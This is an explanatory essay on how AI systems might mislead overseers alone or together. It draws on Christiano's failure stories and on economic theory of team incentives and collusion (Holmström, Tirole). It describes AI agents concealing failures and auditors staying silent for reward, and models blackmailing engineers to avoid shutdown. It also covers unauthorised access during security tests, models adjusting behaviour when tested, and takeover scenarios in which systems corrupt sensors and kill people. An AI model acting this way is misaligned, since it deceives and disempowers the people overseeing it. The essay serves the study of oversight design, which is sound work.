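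How reassuring this is depends partly on how developers build future systems. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly from the rewards of its attempts. Christiano's argument also covers systems that search for high-scoring actions, and such a system could choose to tamper without having tried it before. A question posted on the forum LessWrong, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, reports that the writer Gwern disputed Turner's conclusion on similar grounds, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

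Language models have read about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. During an early attempt at a task, a model might therefore think about what will score well, and training could strengthen that way of thinking if the attempt succeeded. Observers can't easily tell whether this has happened, because a model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" might be pursuing reward or might only mean that it wants to do the task well.

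However, the answer doesn't matter for much of the worry about single systems. Wen's graders accepted more wrong answers whether or not the models wanted approval, and a traveller is left without a flight even if the chatbot lied out of habit. These habits also extended beyond the exact situations in training. The programming models were rewarded for passing two tests from an existing set, and went on to pass tests that graders wrote themselves. The booking chatbot's lies depended on an error the user couldn't see, so even a habit can depend on what an overseer is able to check.

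Williams and colleagues looked for signs of motive by letting a trained model write private reasoning before it answered, which it had not done in training. The model almost always justified encouraging harmful behaviour by appealing to the user's well-being, and rarely gave an openly harmful reason. They call this motivated reasoning, after the human tendency to find arguments for what one already wants to do. This is weak evidence about motives, because written reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's answers, but it looks more like the model was justifying a habit than planning to maximise reward.

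Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) uses the same term for a much more capable system. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, the company blamed its operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A model could have either problem without having reward as a goal.

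The less a feared behaviour resembles what the system did in training, the less habits can explain it. A system that has learned to write persuasive summaries has no obvious reason to disable a camera or protect another system's false report. A system whose goal was a high score might do either if it worked out that this would help. Turner's objection therefore does not undermine most of the case about misleading reports, but it weakens predictions of large, unfamiliar schemes, which require either a goal that extends to new situations or a series of smaller steps that training rewarded.

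### Whether good conduct carries over

If developers could teach honesty that held up in unfamiliar situations, they wouldn't have to catch every deception in training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give the most detailed evidence that good conduct can carry over to such situations. They studied a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In a fictional test scenario, a model learns that engineers are about to shut it down and that it could stop them with blackmail. Models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail.

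Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 examples in which the AI faced similar dilemmas and declined to misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate them. The average rate of misbehaviour across three such tests, covering blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

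A different set of examples, with one twenty-eighth as much data as the larger set of dilemmas, also brought misbehaviour down to about 1%. In these, a person rather than the AI faced the dilemma and asked the AI for advice. The AI gave a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

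Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning. That round used tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so it doesn't show whether the benefits would survive rewards that favour misleading people.

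The same work shows that good behavior on a test can fail to carry over to other situations. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone there. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test can make a model look safe without making it much safer, and can make the problem harder for developers to notice.

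Seven months later, Lindsey gave a less hopeful account of the same company's models, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Lindsey was describing how such efforts often turn out, while Kutasov and colleagues were searching for the methods that carried over best. They tested mostly older models and found that more obvious methods didn't. Together, the accounts suggest that good conduct can carry over, but developers can't assume it has just because a model passes the tests it was trained for.

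Neither account settles Christiano's fork. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the blackmail came mainly from gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, and not from rewards that encouraged it. Filling those gaps is probably easier than overcoming a reward that encourages bad behavior. They say they don't believe their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. They also caution that older safety data may carry over less well as companies train on results in a wider range of tasks, and that developers still need to make rewards consistent with the conduct they want.

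## Why would several systems mislead people together?

An AI system that misleads its overseer can do only limited harm if another system reports it. Christiano expects that as AI systems spread, they will do most of the monitoring of each other, because they will act too quickly for people to check. The overseer then depends on each system to report the problems it finds in another's work.

Several systems could come to support the same false picture in at least four ways:

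- The overseer gives them a shared score, so a report that lowers it costs them all.
- They have separate scores, but all of these fall when one system reports trouble.
- They are copies of one model with the same learned habit, so they mislead her in the same way without any contact.
- They agree to mislead her, usually because each can offer the other something in return.

Suppose the saver's bank uses one AI system to invest her pension, another to check the trades and a third to write to her each month. The bank could score all three on her balance, or it could score the adviser on the balance, the checker on how many accounts it clears without a dispute, and the letter writer on whether she stays with the bank. Either way, all three would score worse if one of them questioned a price in her account. If the bank built all three from the same model, they might also all tend to accept such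 prices. The three systems could therefore all leave the price unquestioned without exchanging any messages about her.

### A builder and an auditor

Adding a second AI system to the earlier example of an agent that hides its failures shows how silence can be rewarded. The second system, the auditor, checks the work of the first, the builder, and notices every concealed failure. As before, the builder scores 0 for admitting a failure, 1 for concealing one that the overseer never discovers, and −4 for concealing one that she does. Even if the auditor stays silent, the overseer later discovers a concealed failure with probability 0.1.

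The auditor scores 1 for passing work that causes no trouble and −4 for passing a failure that surfaces later. A concealed failure has a 0.1 chance of surfacing, so the auditor's expected score for staying silent about one is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5. If it reports the failure, it scores a fixed amount, b.

| After the builder fails | Builder's expected score | Auditor's expected score |
|---|---:|---:|
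| builder admits it | 0 | 1 |
| builder conceals it, auditor stays silent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| builder conceals it, auditor reports it | −4 | b |

If b, the auditor's reward for reporting a concealed failure, is below 0.5, the auditor does best to stay silent. If the auditor stays silent, the builder does best to conceal its failures. Each behaviour is the best reply to the other, which economists call a Nash equilibrium, and the two systems can reach it without communicating. Training with a reward of 0.3 would therefore favour an auditor that kept quiet, even though the overseer might think the reward was a safeguard.

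If the reward for reporting, b, is above 0.5, the auditor does best to report, and the builder does best to admit its failures. This threshold rises as failures become harder to discover. If a concealed failure would surface only 2% of the time, the auditor gets an average of 0.98 − 0.08 = 0.9 from staying silent, so the overseer must offer more than 0.9 for a report.

A second auditor can make silence riskier. Suppose that both auditors notice the failure and that each would score 0.2 for reporting it. Staying silent scores 0.5 if the other auditor is also silent, but −4 if the other reports, because the report exposes the silence. Each auditor therefore does best to do what it expects the other to do. If it thinks the other will report with probability q, its expected score for silence is 0.5 − 4.5q, which is less than 0.2 once q exceeds only about 7%. Two auditors that have only ever seen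 each other stay silent may put q below that, and so both stay silent.

Christiano describes a similar pair of stable outcomes for society as a whole. As long as AI systems expect others to stop them from misbehaving, each does best by behaving well. If they come to expect others to join in, each may do better by misbehaving, as in a human revolt.

### One score for the whole team

The economist Bengt Holmström asked in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) how to pay a team when people can see what it produced but not what each member contributed.

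Suppose two partners split their earnings equally. An extra hour of work by either one would bring in $20, and each partner values an hour of free time at $12. Together, the partners would be $8 better off if one of them worked the extra hour, but that partner would receive only $10 and so would rather take the hour off, which economists call free riding.

To make the hour worthwhile, the partners could agree that whoever skips it loses the full $20. But nobody can tell which of them skipped it, so both would have to lose $20. Their combined pay would then have to fall by $40 when earnings fall by only $20, which is impossible if they must divide all the earnings between themselves.

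Holmström proved that this problem is general. If a team's members divide all its output among themselves, and their pay can depend only on the total, no rule for dividing it gets them all to work the most efficient amount. Border (2004) sets out the proof in notes titled *Moral hazard in teams*. The proof covers rules with sudden jumps in pay as well as smooth ones. It assumes that members care only about their pay and their own effort, and that every member's work adds to the output.

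The solution is to let some of the money leave the team. In Border's example, each member gets a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. The bonuses add up to less than the output, but each is worth more to the member than the effort it requires, so no member gains by shirking if everyone else does their part. Holmström and Tirole (1987), in *The Theory of the Firm*, call this separation of output from pay "budget-breaking". It gives a firm with an outside owner an advantage over a partnership.

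AI developers don't face Holmström's constraint, because a reward in training is a number and not a share of the earnings. A developer can give the full score to every agent in a team of a hundred, but this also gives every agent a reason to protect the score. Holmström's theorem assumes that people observe the team's output correctly. If the overseer sees only a measured outcome, an all-or-nothing bonus rewards every member when one hides a shortfall, including members who did their own work perfectly. For example, if the auditor shared the builder's score, it would get −4 for reporting a concealed failure and 0.5 for staying silent.

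Comparing the agents with one another may not solve this. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his 2016 Nobel lecture, Holmström explains that comparing colleagues can help an employer separate effort from luck, because they often face the same outside conditions. But he warns that when people work together, comparing them can harm cooperation or lead to collusion. For instance, if an overseer scores three agents only on how they rank against each other, they lose nothing if they all do equally little.

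Another traditional answer, from the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, is to add a monitor. Holmström and Tirole explain that a monitor with a share of the team's output becomes another member who can shirk. Alchian and Demsetz therefore proposed paying the workers fixed amounts and giving the monitor whatever was left. Holmström and Tirole note that supervisors in firms rarely have a claim to this remainder. The proposal has a further weakness for an AI auditor, because the overseer can base the auditor's reward only on what she measures. An auditor that received the measured surplus would gain by ignoring an error that made the surplus look larger.

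### The same habit in many copies

People can distort the same picture without agreeing to. In his lecture, Holmström recalls his first job, collecting data from factories for a planning model at Ahlstrom, a large Finnish company. The people supplying the data wanted to know which numbers would get their own factory enough money. He became increasingly worried that they were gaming the model, and eventually recommended abandoning it. Headquarters would have had an unreliable picture of the whole company even if no two factories had spoken to each other.

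Those factories had similar interests, but copies of an AI model also share the habits they learned in training. If a model has learned to overlook a certain kind of failure, using another copy to check its work adds little, however the overseer scores them.

Suppose the builder succeeds 60% of the time and conceals every failure. Three auditors check its work. Each misses 30% of concealed failures and never raises a false alarm. If they miss failures independently, all three will miss only 2.7% of them, and the chance that the work has failed after three clean reports is about 1.8%. But if the auditors are copies that miss the same failures, all three will miss 30% of them, and the chance that the work has failed after three clean reports is nearly 17%. An overseer who assumed that these copies were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than nine.

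This is an extreme case of what Holmström calls the informativeness principle, which says that an additional signal is useful for setting someone's pay only if it tells the employer more about what they did than the existing signals do. The second and third copies add no information. Real copies probably fall between the two extremes, since they may receive different instructions or look at different files, and a model's output is usually somewhat random. Still, the concern applies to current methods. When DeepSeek had the network it was training grade its own attempts, for example, any mistaken preference in the network could affect both the attempt and the grade.

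Copies of an AI system that each mislead a different saver about her account are acting separately. But if a regulator combines their reports to judge whether the bank is sound, the copies jointly mislead the regulator, even if they don't know the regulator exists. Turner's objection has little force here, because a habit of misleading people is enough to cause this.

### Paying for silence

Now suppose the builder can do something for the auditor in return for silence. Once the builder has concealed a failure, it expects 0.5 if the auditor stays silent and −4 if the auditor reports it, so it would give as much as 4.5 for silence. The auditor already expects 0.5 from staying silent, so it could get at most 5 in total. To be sure of a report, the overseer must therefore set b above 5, which is ten times the threshold when the builder can offer nothing.

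A lower b can still deter a builder that plans ahead. If b is 3, the builder would have to give the auditor at least 2.5, leaving itself with −2, so it would have done better to admit the failure. Planning to conceal a failure and reward the auditor for silence is worthwhile only if b is below 1. If b is between 1 and 5, the danger is a builder that conceals a failure out of habit, or because it misjudged the auditor, and looks for help afterwards.

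Raising b above 5 creates a new problem if the two systems can trade. Suppose b is 6 and the builder is about to admit a failure, which would give the builder 0 and the auditor 1. The auditor could instead offer the builder 4.5 to conceal the failure, and then report it. The builder would get 0.5 and the auditor 1.5, so both would gain from arranging the concealment. The overseer would do better to prevent such transfers than to try to outbid them.

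Jean Tirole developed the economic theory of such arrangements in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper that led to a published article in 1986. His model has three levels: a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The agent does the work, and the supervisor learns things about the work that the principal can't see. Restaurant owners, head waiters and waiters fit this pattern, as do investors, auditors and the firms they audit.

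In Tirole's main example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample. The employer has to pay before she can judge the quality herself. If she can see every payment between the people involved, she can get honest reports cheaply by paying the engineer the same wage whatever he reports, so that he has no reason to lie. She pays the worker less when the sample contains more faulty parts.

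This arrangement fails if the worker can secretly repay the engineer. The worker loses money when the engineer reports faults, so both can gain if the engineer understates the faults and they share the savings. Paying the engineer less for bad reports doesn't help, because then he also gains from hiding faults. Tirole shows that in this extreme case the employer can't get the information at any price and would not hire the engineer.

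Supervision regains some value if the employer later learns something about the true quality, because she can then make the engineer's pay depend on what she learns. The overseer in the auditor example can do the same, since one in ten concealed failures surfaces even if the auditor stays silent.

Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly as evidence that supervisors protect the people they supervise. Crozier found that foremen usually sided with their workers and that managers had great difficulty getting information from them. This fits the theory, though foremen might also side with workers out of loyalty or because they think the rules are unfair. Tirole expected most hidden payments to take forms other than money. He also argued that long relationships make such arrangements easier to sustain, which could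 help explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts.

A supervisor can also agree not to monitor the agent. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. The agent pays the supervisor for this in advance, instead of paying for a false report afterwards. Bac and Kucuksenel show that the principal can ignore this type of collusion if monitoring is cheap and likely to turn up information. An AI auditor that skipped the one test likely to expose a failure would have the same effect, even if every statement in its report were true.

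### How AI systems differ from employees

The comparison with firms is strongest on information. A supervisor in a firm knows more about the work than the employer does, can choose what to report, and may be rewarded for leaving things out. All of this can also be true of an AI supervisor.

The argument is weaker when cooperation depends on returned favours. A foreman can do a worker a favour today because he expects one back next month. AI systems in training usually can't transfer their scores to each other, and a favour returned on a later task may not strengthen the behaviour that prompted it. In the DeepSeek procedure, an attempt's weight depends only on the rewards for attempts at the same question. Training could teach two systems to trade favours if they worked together through many steps and received their scores at the end. Otherwise, systems would probably trade favours only if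 they pursued high scores as a goal and expected to deal with each other again. The experiments on single systems leave it unclear how common such goals are.

On the other hand, AI systems may find it easier than people do to rely on each other. In Tirole's model, the worker and the engineer can't go to court to enforce a bribe, so they need some other reason to trust each other. A builder and an auditor that are copies of one model may respond to a concealed failure in the same way without promising each other anything. The theory of firms could therefore lead us to underestimate the risk from copies.

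Unlike employers, developers can also record every message between two systems, replay the same situation thousands of times with different rewards, and retrain both systems. Tirole's results depend on transfers that the principal can't observe, but a developer may be able to observe most transfers between AI systems if it looks.

A bonus that depends on the whole team exposes each member to the others' mistakes. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that Holmström's solution does not generally work for people who dislike risk. Training that raises an AI system's average score does not build in this dislike, so group rewards may work better on AI systems than on people. Unfortunately, this applies whether the rewards are for good work or for measurements that make the work look good.

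### Does collusion have to be secret?

People disagree about which of these arrangements to call collusion. One view defines collusion as a secret agreement. By this definition, agents that divide up a large coding task are cooperating, because they would tell an outsider what they were doing, but they would be colluding if they organised the work on a message board they wanted to keep hidden. This definition gives investigators something specific to look for. It also explains why a monitor that openly reports an agent to a person is not colluding with that person against the agent.

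Others think collusion is just cooperation that people don't want. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), for example, defines it as "undesirable cooperation". Companies that fix prices have solved a coordination problem from their own point of view, and only their customers have reason to object. An agreement between AI companies to slow down their training would be similar in form, but many people would welcome it. Secrecy doesn't separate the good cases from the bad ones either, since friends planning a surprise party agree in secret and hardly anyone would call it collusion.

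The two definitions agree on most of the cases that worry safety researchers, because as long as people have more power than AI systems, systems that cooperate against them will usually have to hide it. One exception occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents cheated together. Many observers called it collusion, but METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found little sign that the agents were hiding from people. Judging agents only by results makes such exceptions more likely, because agents that need to fool only an automatic scorer have no reason to keep secrets from people who aren't watching.

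For AI oversight, a more useful definition of collusion is cooperation among systems, secret or not, against the party they are meant to serve. Unlike the word "undesirable", this specifies whose interests count. Copies of a system that share a blind spot would not be colluding, since they don't cooperate, but they could still mislead an overseer together. A builder and an auditor that have each learned to rely on the other's behaviour are a borderline case, like companies that keep prices high without discussing them.

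The dispute also affects how developers might prevent collusion. Some safety researchers argued in 2026 that training agents to work together on large tasks also teaches them to cooperate in ways people don't want. Developers train groups of agents on programming projects that no single agent could easily complete. The agents succeed by dividing up the work, following shared rules and anticipating one another with little communication. If a flawed score then makes cheating the best way to complete a task, the agents may organise the cheating as they would any other project. The researchers argued that wanted and unwanted cooperation have so much in common that it would be hard to teach agents one without the other.

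The argument is more convincing about what agents can do than about what they will do. Developers already train models to refuse some kinds of research on viruses, even though the models know enough biology to help. They might also train agents to refuse to help one another cheat. This could be harder, because a model can often recognise virus research from the request alone but may have to work out who a joint project would harm. The argument also relies on the two kinds of cooperation being similar. Comparing agents trained in teams with otherwise similar agents trained alone would provide stronger evidence.

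### When silence should not last

The incentive to mislead together disappears if the auditor gains by reporting and nobody can reward it for staying silent. As with the builder, a heavier penalty lowers the threshold. If the auditor's penalty for passing a failure that surfaces later is 9 instead of 4, the expected value of silence is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so any positive b makes reporting the better choice.

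The overseer must also avoid rewarding false alarms. The auditor scores 1 for passing good work, so if b, its reward for reporting a failure, is 0.8, it does best to report concealed failures and pass everything else. If b is above 1 and she can't tell true reports from false ones, it does best to report everything. So she can offer a large reward only for failures she can confirm.

To stop the builder from returning the auditor's favour, the overseer has to control what the builder can do for the auditor. Systems that review each other's work can trade lenient reviews, but a builder that never reviews the auditor's work can't offer one. Changing the pairs often would also make it harder to return a favour later.

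None of this helps if the auditor misses the same failures as the builder, because it can't report them. The overseer needs an auditor that makes different mistakes, perhaps because it was trained differently or can see different evidence. She also has to act on its reports. If they have no consequences for the builder, it has no reason to stop concealing failures.

Even a successful arrangement could weaken over time. Once the auditor reports reliably, the builder does best to admit its failures, so the auditor rarely encounters a concealed one. Further training then rarely rewards the auditor for reporting, and it might become less reliable until the builder again benefits from hiding failures. The overseer could prevent this by occasionally planting failures for the auditor to find, or by using a design that rewards one system for exposing another.

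## How could good reports end in human loss of control?

An overseer could fix every weakness she finds in her checks and still lose control if AI systems come to run the checks and she can no longer tell whether the checks work. Christiano imagined how this might happen in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In the story, the score that developers use in training doesn't quite capture what people want (a failure of outer alignment), and AI systems keep seeking outcomes that will look good to people in hindsight.

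### Early frauds

The story begins with an economic boom in which AI systems run factories, warehouses and shipping, design robots, and invest in companies. At first people broadly understand what the systems are doing. Then the factories become so complicated that nobody can say what the robots are doing, or whether a design gives up too much reliability to save money. The case for an investment rests on strange predictions about the next six months of the economy, which people can't assess. So they judge the systems by results. Amazon pays its shareholders, consumers like the products, and the numbers in people's investment accounts go up. Nobody has fought a war with the new drones, but American cities stay safe in elaborate war games.

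In this story, Christiano assumes that AI systems handle long projects so well that people must use them to stay competitive. The story also requires that nobody has found an equally productive way to train systems on plans that people understand.

Some of the good results turn out to be false. An AI adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the client finds out only when he tries to withdraw it. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output to produce an excellent fourth-quarter report with no revenue behind it. In one war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city, as long as the enemy corrupts the city's communications to make everything seem fine.

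The Ponzi scheme requires only one system that acts on an incentive to mislead, but the factory example also requires auditors who go along with it. Like the auditor in the builder example, they would go along if they scored better by approving false figures than by reporting them. Christiano doesn't explain what his auditors gained. The exchange is clearer in the war game, where the attackers get the city and the defenders keep their score.

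### Successful repairs

People fix these problems fairly easily. An adviser now gets a large negative reward if an investment ever turns out to be a fraud. When someone corrects an audit, trainers use the corrected figures and add a penalty. The military starts checking satellites as well as communications from the city. AI systems learn to produce a good quarter and to make sure nothing looks suspicious the next year either.

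Of the possibilities Christiano describes, the story now follows the one in which systems avoid only the fraud that people would eventually discover. Such systems work honestly while people discover nearly all fraud, so people learn little from years of good behaviour about what the systems would do if discovery became unlikely.

The checks keep getting better, and people audit the auditors. If someone threatens an auditor, the office cameras or the email records will show it, and if someone corrupts one camera's feed, a hundred others are still recording.

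### Checks that people can't follow

Christiano uses the example of drone crime to show how people could stop understanding what protects them. Drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort without anyone proving who is responsible, so every city needs automated defences. New regulations then make attacks easier to trace. People notice many more cameras and some complicated bookkeeping but don't otherwise understand how the regulations work, though they can see that they are safe. Whoever is behind a harmful drone now pays for the damage, and AI systems everywhere learn to avoid causing it.

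AI systems run this arrangement and constantly upgrade it. People judge it by its results, as they judge treaties between states by whether anyone is dying. Eventually the only real goal of the systems that maintain it is that nobody ever reports a problem.

At this point people are judging the checkers only by results too. The story assumes that they score the checkers on the absence of reported trouble and have no independent way to find trouble that goes unreported. An overseer who regularly planted faults would instead be scoring her auditors on whether they found them, at least while she could still invent faults that resembled the real dangers. The story also assumes that people's understanding grows far more slowly than the automated economy changes, even though they have extremely capable AI tutors and are better educated than ever.

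For a time, AI watchdogs can explain why some development is dangerous, and people act on the warnings. Later, nobody can tell the real warnings from the false ones. Some AI auditors report no problem. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand. Investigators who take a factory apart find huge numbers of components they can't understand. They can follow a machine along the supply chain and still not learn what it is for.

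Suppose 1% of factories are secretly making weapons. If a watchdog flags 90% of those factories and 1% of harmless ones, there is a 48% chance that a flagged factory is making weapons. If the watchdog flags 90% of harmless factories too, the chance is still 1%, and people would be right to ignore its warnings.

Warnings become this useless only if every adviser fails people in one of these ways. A single system that was honest, understood the danger and could explain it would change the story, if people had some reason to believe it over the others. In a discussion of the story, Christiano said that systems that really served people would explain to them how the sensors might become corrupted. He counts the watchdogs among the systems that have gone wrong.

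### A failure that leaves no trace

By now the AI systems forecast and prevent any disaster that cameras would record. This protects people from many dangers, but not from a disaster that doesn't change the reports.

In the end, AI systems put security flaws into sensors, disrupt communications and destroy cameras too quickly for anyone to notice. They seize data centres and replace the training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. The records show everything going perfectly, while people are dead or powerless.

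This last step depends on the strongest assumptions about the systems. They must still care about what the records show in a situation unlike anything in their training, and they must prefer seizing the records to continuing to earn good ones. Turner's objection is strongest here, because habits learned in training can't easily explain such an unfamiliar scheme.

The systems can mislead people together without agreeing on a plan. Christiano explained that each one separately seeks an outcome that people will judge to be good in hindsight. The machines that build the sensors leave weaknesses for attackers who will help make things look fine, and the attackers use them. But enough systems must act this way that no other system gets a warning through to people, and the story gives little detail about how they manage it.

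### Christiano's doubts about the story

Christiano wrote that the story has a somewhat harder alignment problem, a more competent society and a worse outcome than he expected. He placed it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these scales. These percentiles describe how far the story departs from his expectations, not how likely it is to happen. The probability of any sequence of events this specific must be much lower.

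Christiano guessed that AI would take between 3 and 30 years to turn a slightly strange world into a completely transformed one, and the story is set near the fast end of that range. He thought a much slower change would be significantly less frightening, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. The story also leaves out alignment research, although he expected a huge amount of it, much of it done by AI systems.

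He also doubted that society would be so united. In a messier version, AI systems commit widespread fraud and theft much earlier, and the institutions that should correct them collapse. That would also be a disaster, but people would notice it.

### Why many systems might fail at once

The story's ending requires a failure across very many systems. In his 2023 talk, Christiano explained how one could come about, using two stable states that he compares to the situations before and during a revolt. In the first, people are basically in control and no system is inclined to disrupt that. The second becomes possible once AI systems acting together could overpower people. In that state, people have no control and no system is deterred by the others.

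Suppose a system scores 1 for doing its normal work, whatever the others do. If it joins an attempt to take control, it scores 2 if the attempt succeeds and −8 if it fails. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected score for joining is 2p − 8(1 − p), which is above 1 only if p is above 90%. A system that expects to act alone will therefore keep working, while one that expects nearly all the others to join may estimate that p is above 90% and join. The same systems with the same scores may therefore keep working or try to take control, depending only on what each expects the others to do.

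A shock could move the world from one state to the other. Christiano's main example is a war, which would make it harder for people to notice and respond to strange behaviour. A few systems might then decide that a takeover would probably succeed. Their behaviour would make the world stranger, which would persuade more systems that people are losing control, and so on. Systems might also deliberately tell each other that it is time to take over. The more easily AI systems could overpower people, the fewer systems it would take to start this process.

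Whether such a cascade happens can depend on small details. Suppose ten systems vary in how cautious they are. The first will misbehave if a war breaks out, the second once one other system has misbehaved, the third once two others have, and so on up to the tenth. A war sets off all ten. But if the second system also waits for two others, only the first misbehaves, and the rest can stop it. In peacetime, nobody could tell these two cases apart by watching the systems work. Ten copies of one model would be equally cautious, so they might all behave well for a long time and then misbehave together, without a smaller failure beforehand to warn people.

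The argument applies only to systems that would take control if they expected to succeed. Christiano said that even in his optimistic scenarios, AI systems would eventually be able to take over by acting together, but that people don't reach that point until they are confident the systems wouldn't try.

### The 2019 version

Most of these ideas appear in Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first of its two parts, AI makes people much better at achieving what they can easily measure, such as fewer reported crimes or more wealth on paper. Preventing crime and having real control over resources are harder to measure, and fall behind. Police forces eventually hide their failures and suppress complaints. People improve the measures for a while, but this work also becomes too complicated for them and turns into more trial and error aimed at something measurable. People may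 never agree that things have gone wrong.

In the second part, training produces some systems that seek influence. They perform well in training and behave helpfully as long as doing so helps them gain influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off a chain of failures among automated systems, and by then people can no longer recover from it. Christiano called the first ending a whimper and the second a bang.

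The 2021 story starts like the first part and ends suddenly, like the second. But its systems seize control because control guarantees good reports, not because they want influence for its own sake. Getting good reports is close to what people actually rewarded, which makes the story more relevant to outcome-only evaluation.

In 2019 Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One reassuring possibility was that training changes systems gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He still found it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default.

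### Would people notice and stop?

In the story, many people notice and are frightened, and for some time they could still shut the factories down and let experts work out what is happening. But a country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can produce good forecasts that show this. Meanwhile, people are getting beautiful new homes and excellent products, and nobody can point to clear harm. Christiano made the same point about competition in 2019, when he wrote that states that put on the brakes would rapidly fall behind.

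Later, people can no longer stop. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated their work. By then people have no other way to get the work done, and the systems could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

This reply is convincing about the late stages. The early stages depend on whether small failures give people enough warning and whether countries can agree to slow down together. A listener at the 2023 talk asked whether AI systems might take over one country first. Christiano said he would be surprised by anything so extreme, but that systems aiming only to control a single computer for 30 seconds would fail in small, visible ways. He said this could be "a great source of evidence". He worried that if developers simply trained later systems not to do the same thing, those systems might learn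 that misbehaviour has to be bigger to succeed. In the 2019 essay he had warned that a society that is good at dealing with small failures might never get a medium-sized one.

Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, report that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May. The company gave no public account until the end of July, and outsiders learned only in August that the situation was much worse than it had implied. People did eventually find out, which no longer happens by the end of Christiano's story.

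### Rival systems and other goals

Systems from rival developers might expose each other's false reports, but Christiano worries that the most advanced systems may all have the same fault because developers produce them in a similar way. Rivalry doesn't guarantee honesty either. In the war game, the attackers and the defending drones were enemies, but both sides gained from the same false picture because the attackers wanted the city and had no interest in telling anyone the truth.

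Still, the story leaves out people who would pay to learn the truth. A company would often profit from proof that a competitor's revenue was fake, and could reward its own AI systems for finding it. This would work as long as people could confirm what the systems found.

Another objection is that real systems would have other goals, and so would act earlier and in other ways. Christiano largely agrees and gives two examples. A system might care only about the data used to train its own copy, so it would need to seize only the computers it runs on and could ignore the world's other sensors. Or it might have some unrelated goal and do well in training to gain power later. Such a system wouldn't need to corrupt any sensors, as long as people couldn't take back the resources it controlled.

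Christiano expected both kinds of system to fail somewhat sooner than the systems in his story. He thought they had more possible technical fixes, but that adding or strengthening sensors would help much less. An overseer might get an earlier warning from such systems, but she would lose the long period in which better measurement kept everyone honest. Christiano chose the simpler version partly because he was interested in outer alignment, and partly because he thought its failures could lead to the more treacherous kind.

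### Christiano's estimates in November 2026

Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes a public lecture in Toronto in which Christiano said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, and "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in control, and that even Donald Trump would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

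A week later, Christiano gave shorter-term figures in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026). He put the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers proceed at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, at about one in three if development doesn't slow. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026).

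Christiano used to be less alarmed. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an earlier interview, he estimated that failing to align AI would make the future 10% worse in expectation, and called this "kind of a random number". That figure covered the whole future, while the 10% he gave in 2026 covers a single year. These figures are all one researcher's judgements, not calculations. Some other experts expect slower progress. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Those estimates are only about AI's capability, and a takeover would require more than that.

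The danger Christiano describes in 2026 also differs from the 2021 story. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that his main short-term worry is the automation of AI development. That leaves no time for AI systems to fill the world with factories and sensors. He had allowed for this in 2019, when he wrote that with fast enough progress the same basic problems would arise inside an AI lab instead of across the world. The reports that matter would then be the lab's own tests of its models. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano told his Toronto audience that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them, and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for.

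He and Hinton also called training on human feedback a temporary "band-aid" because it rewards high scores and doesn't teach systems to help people, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026).

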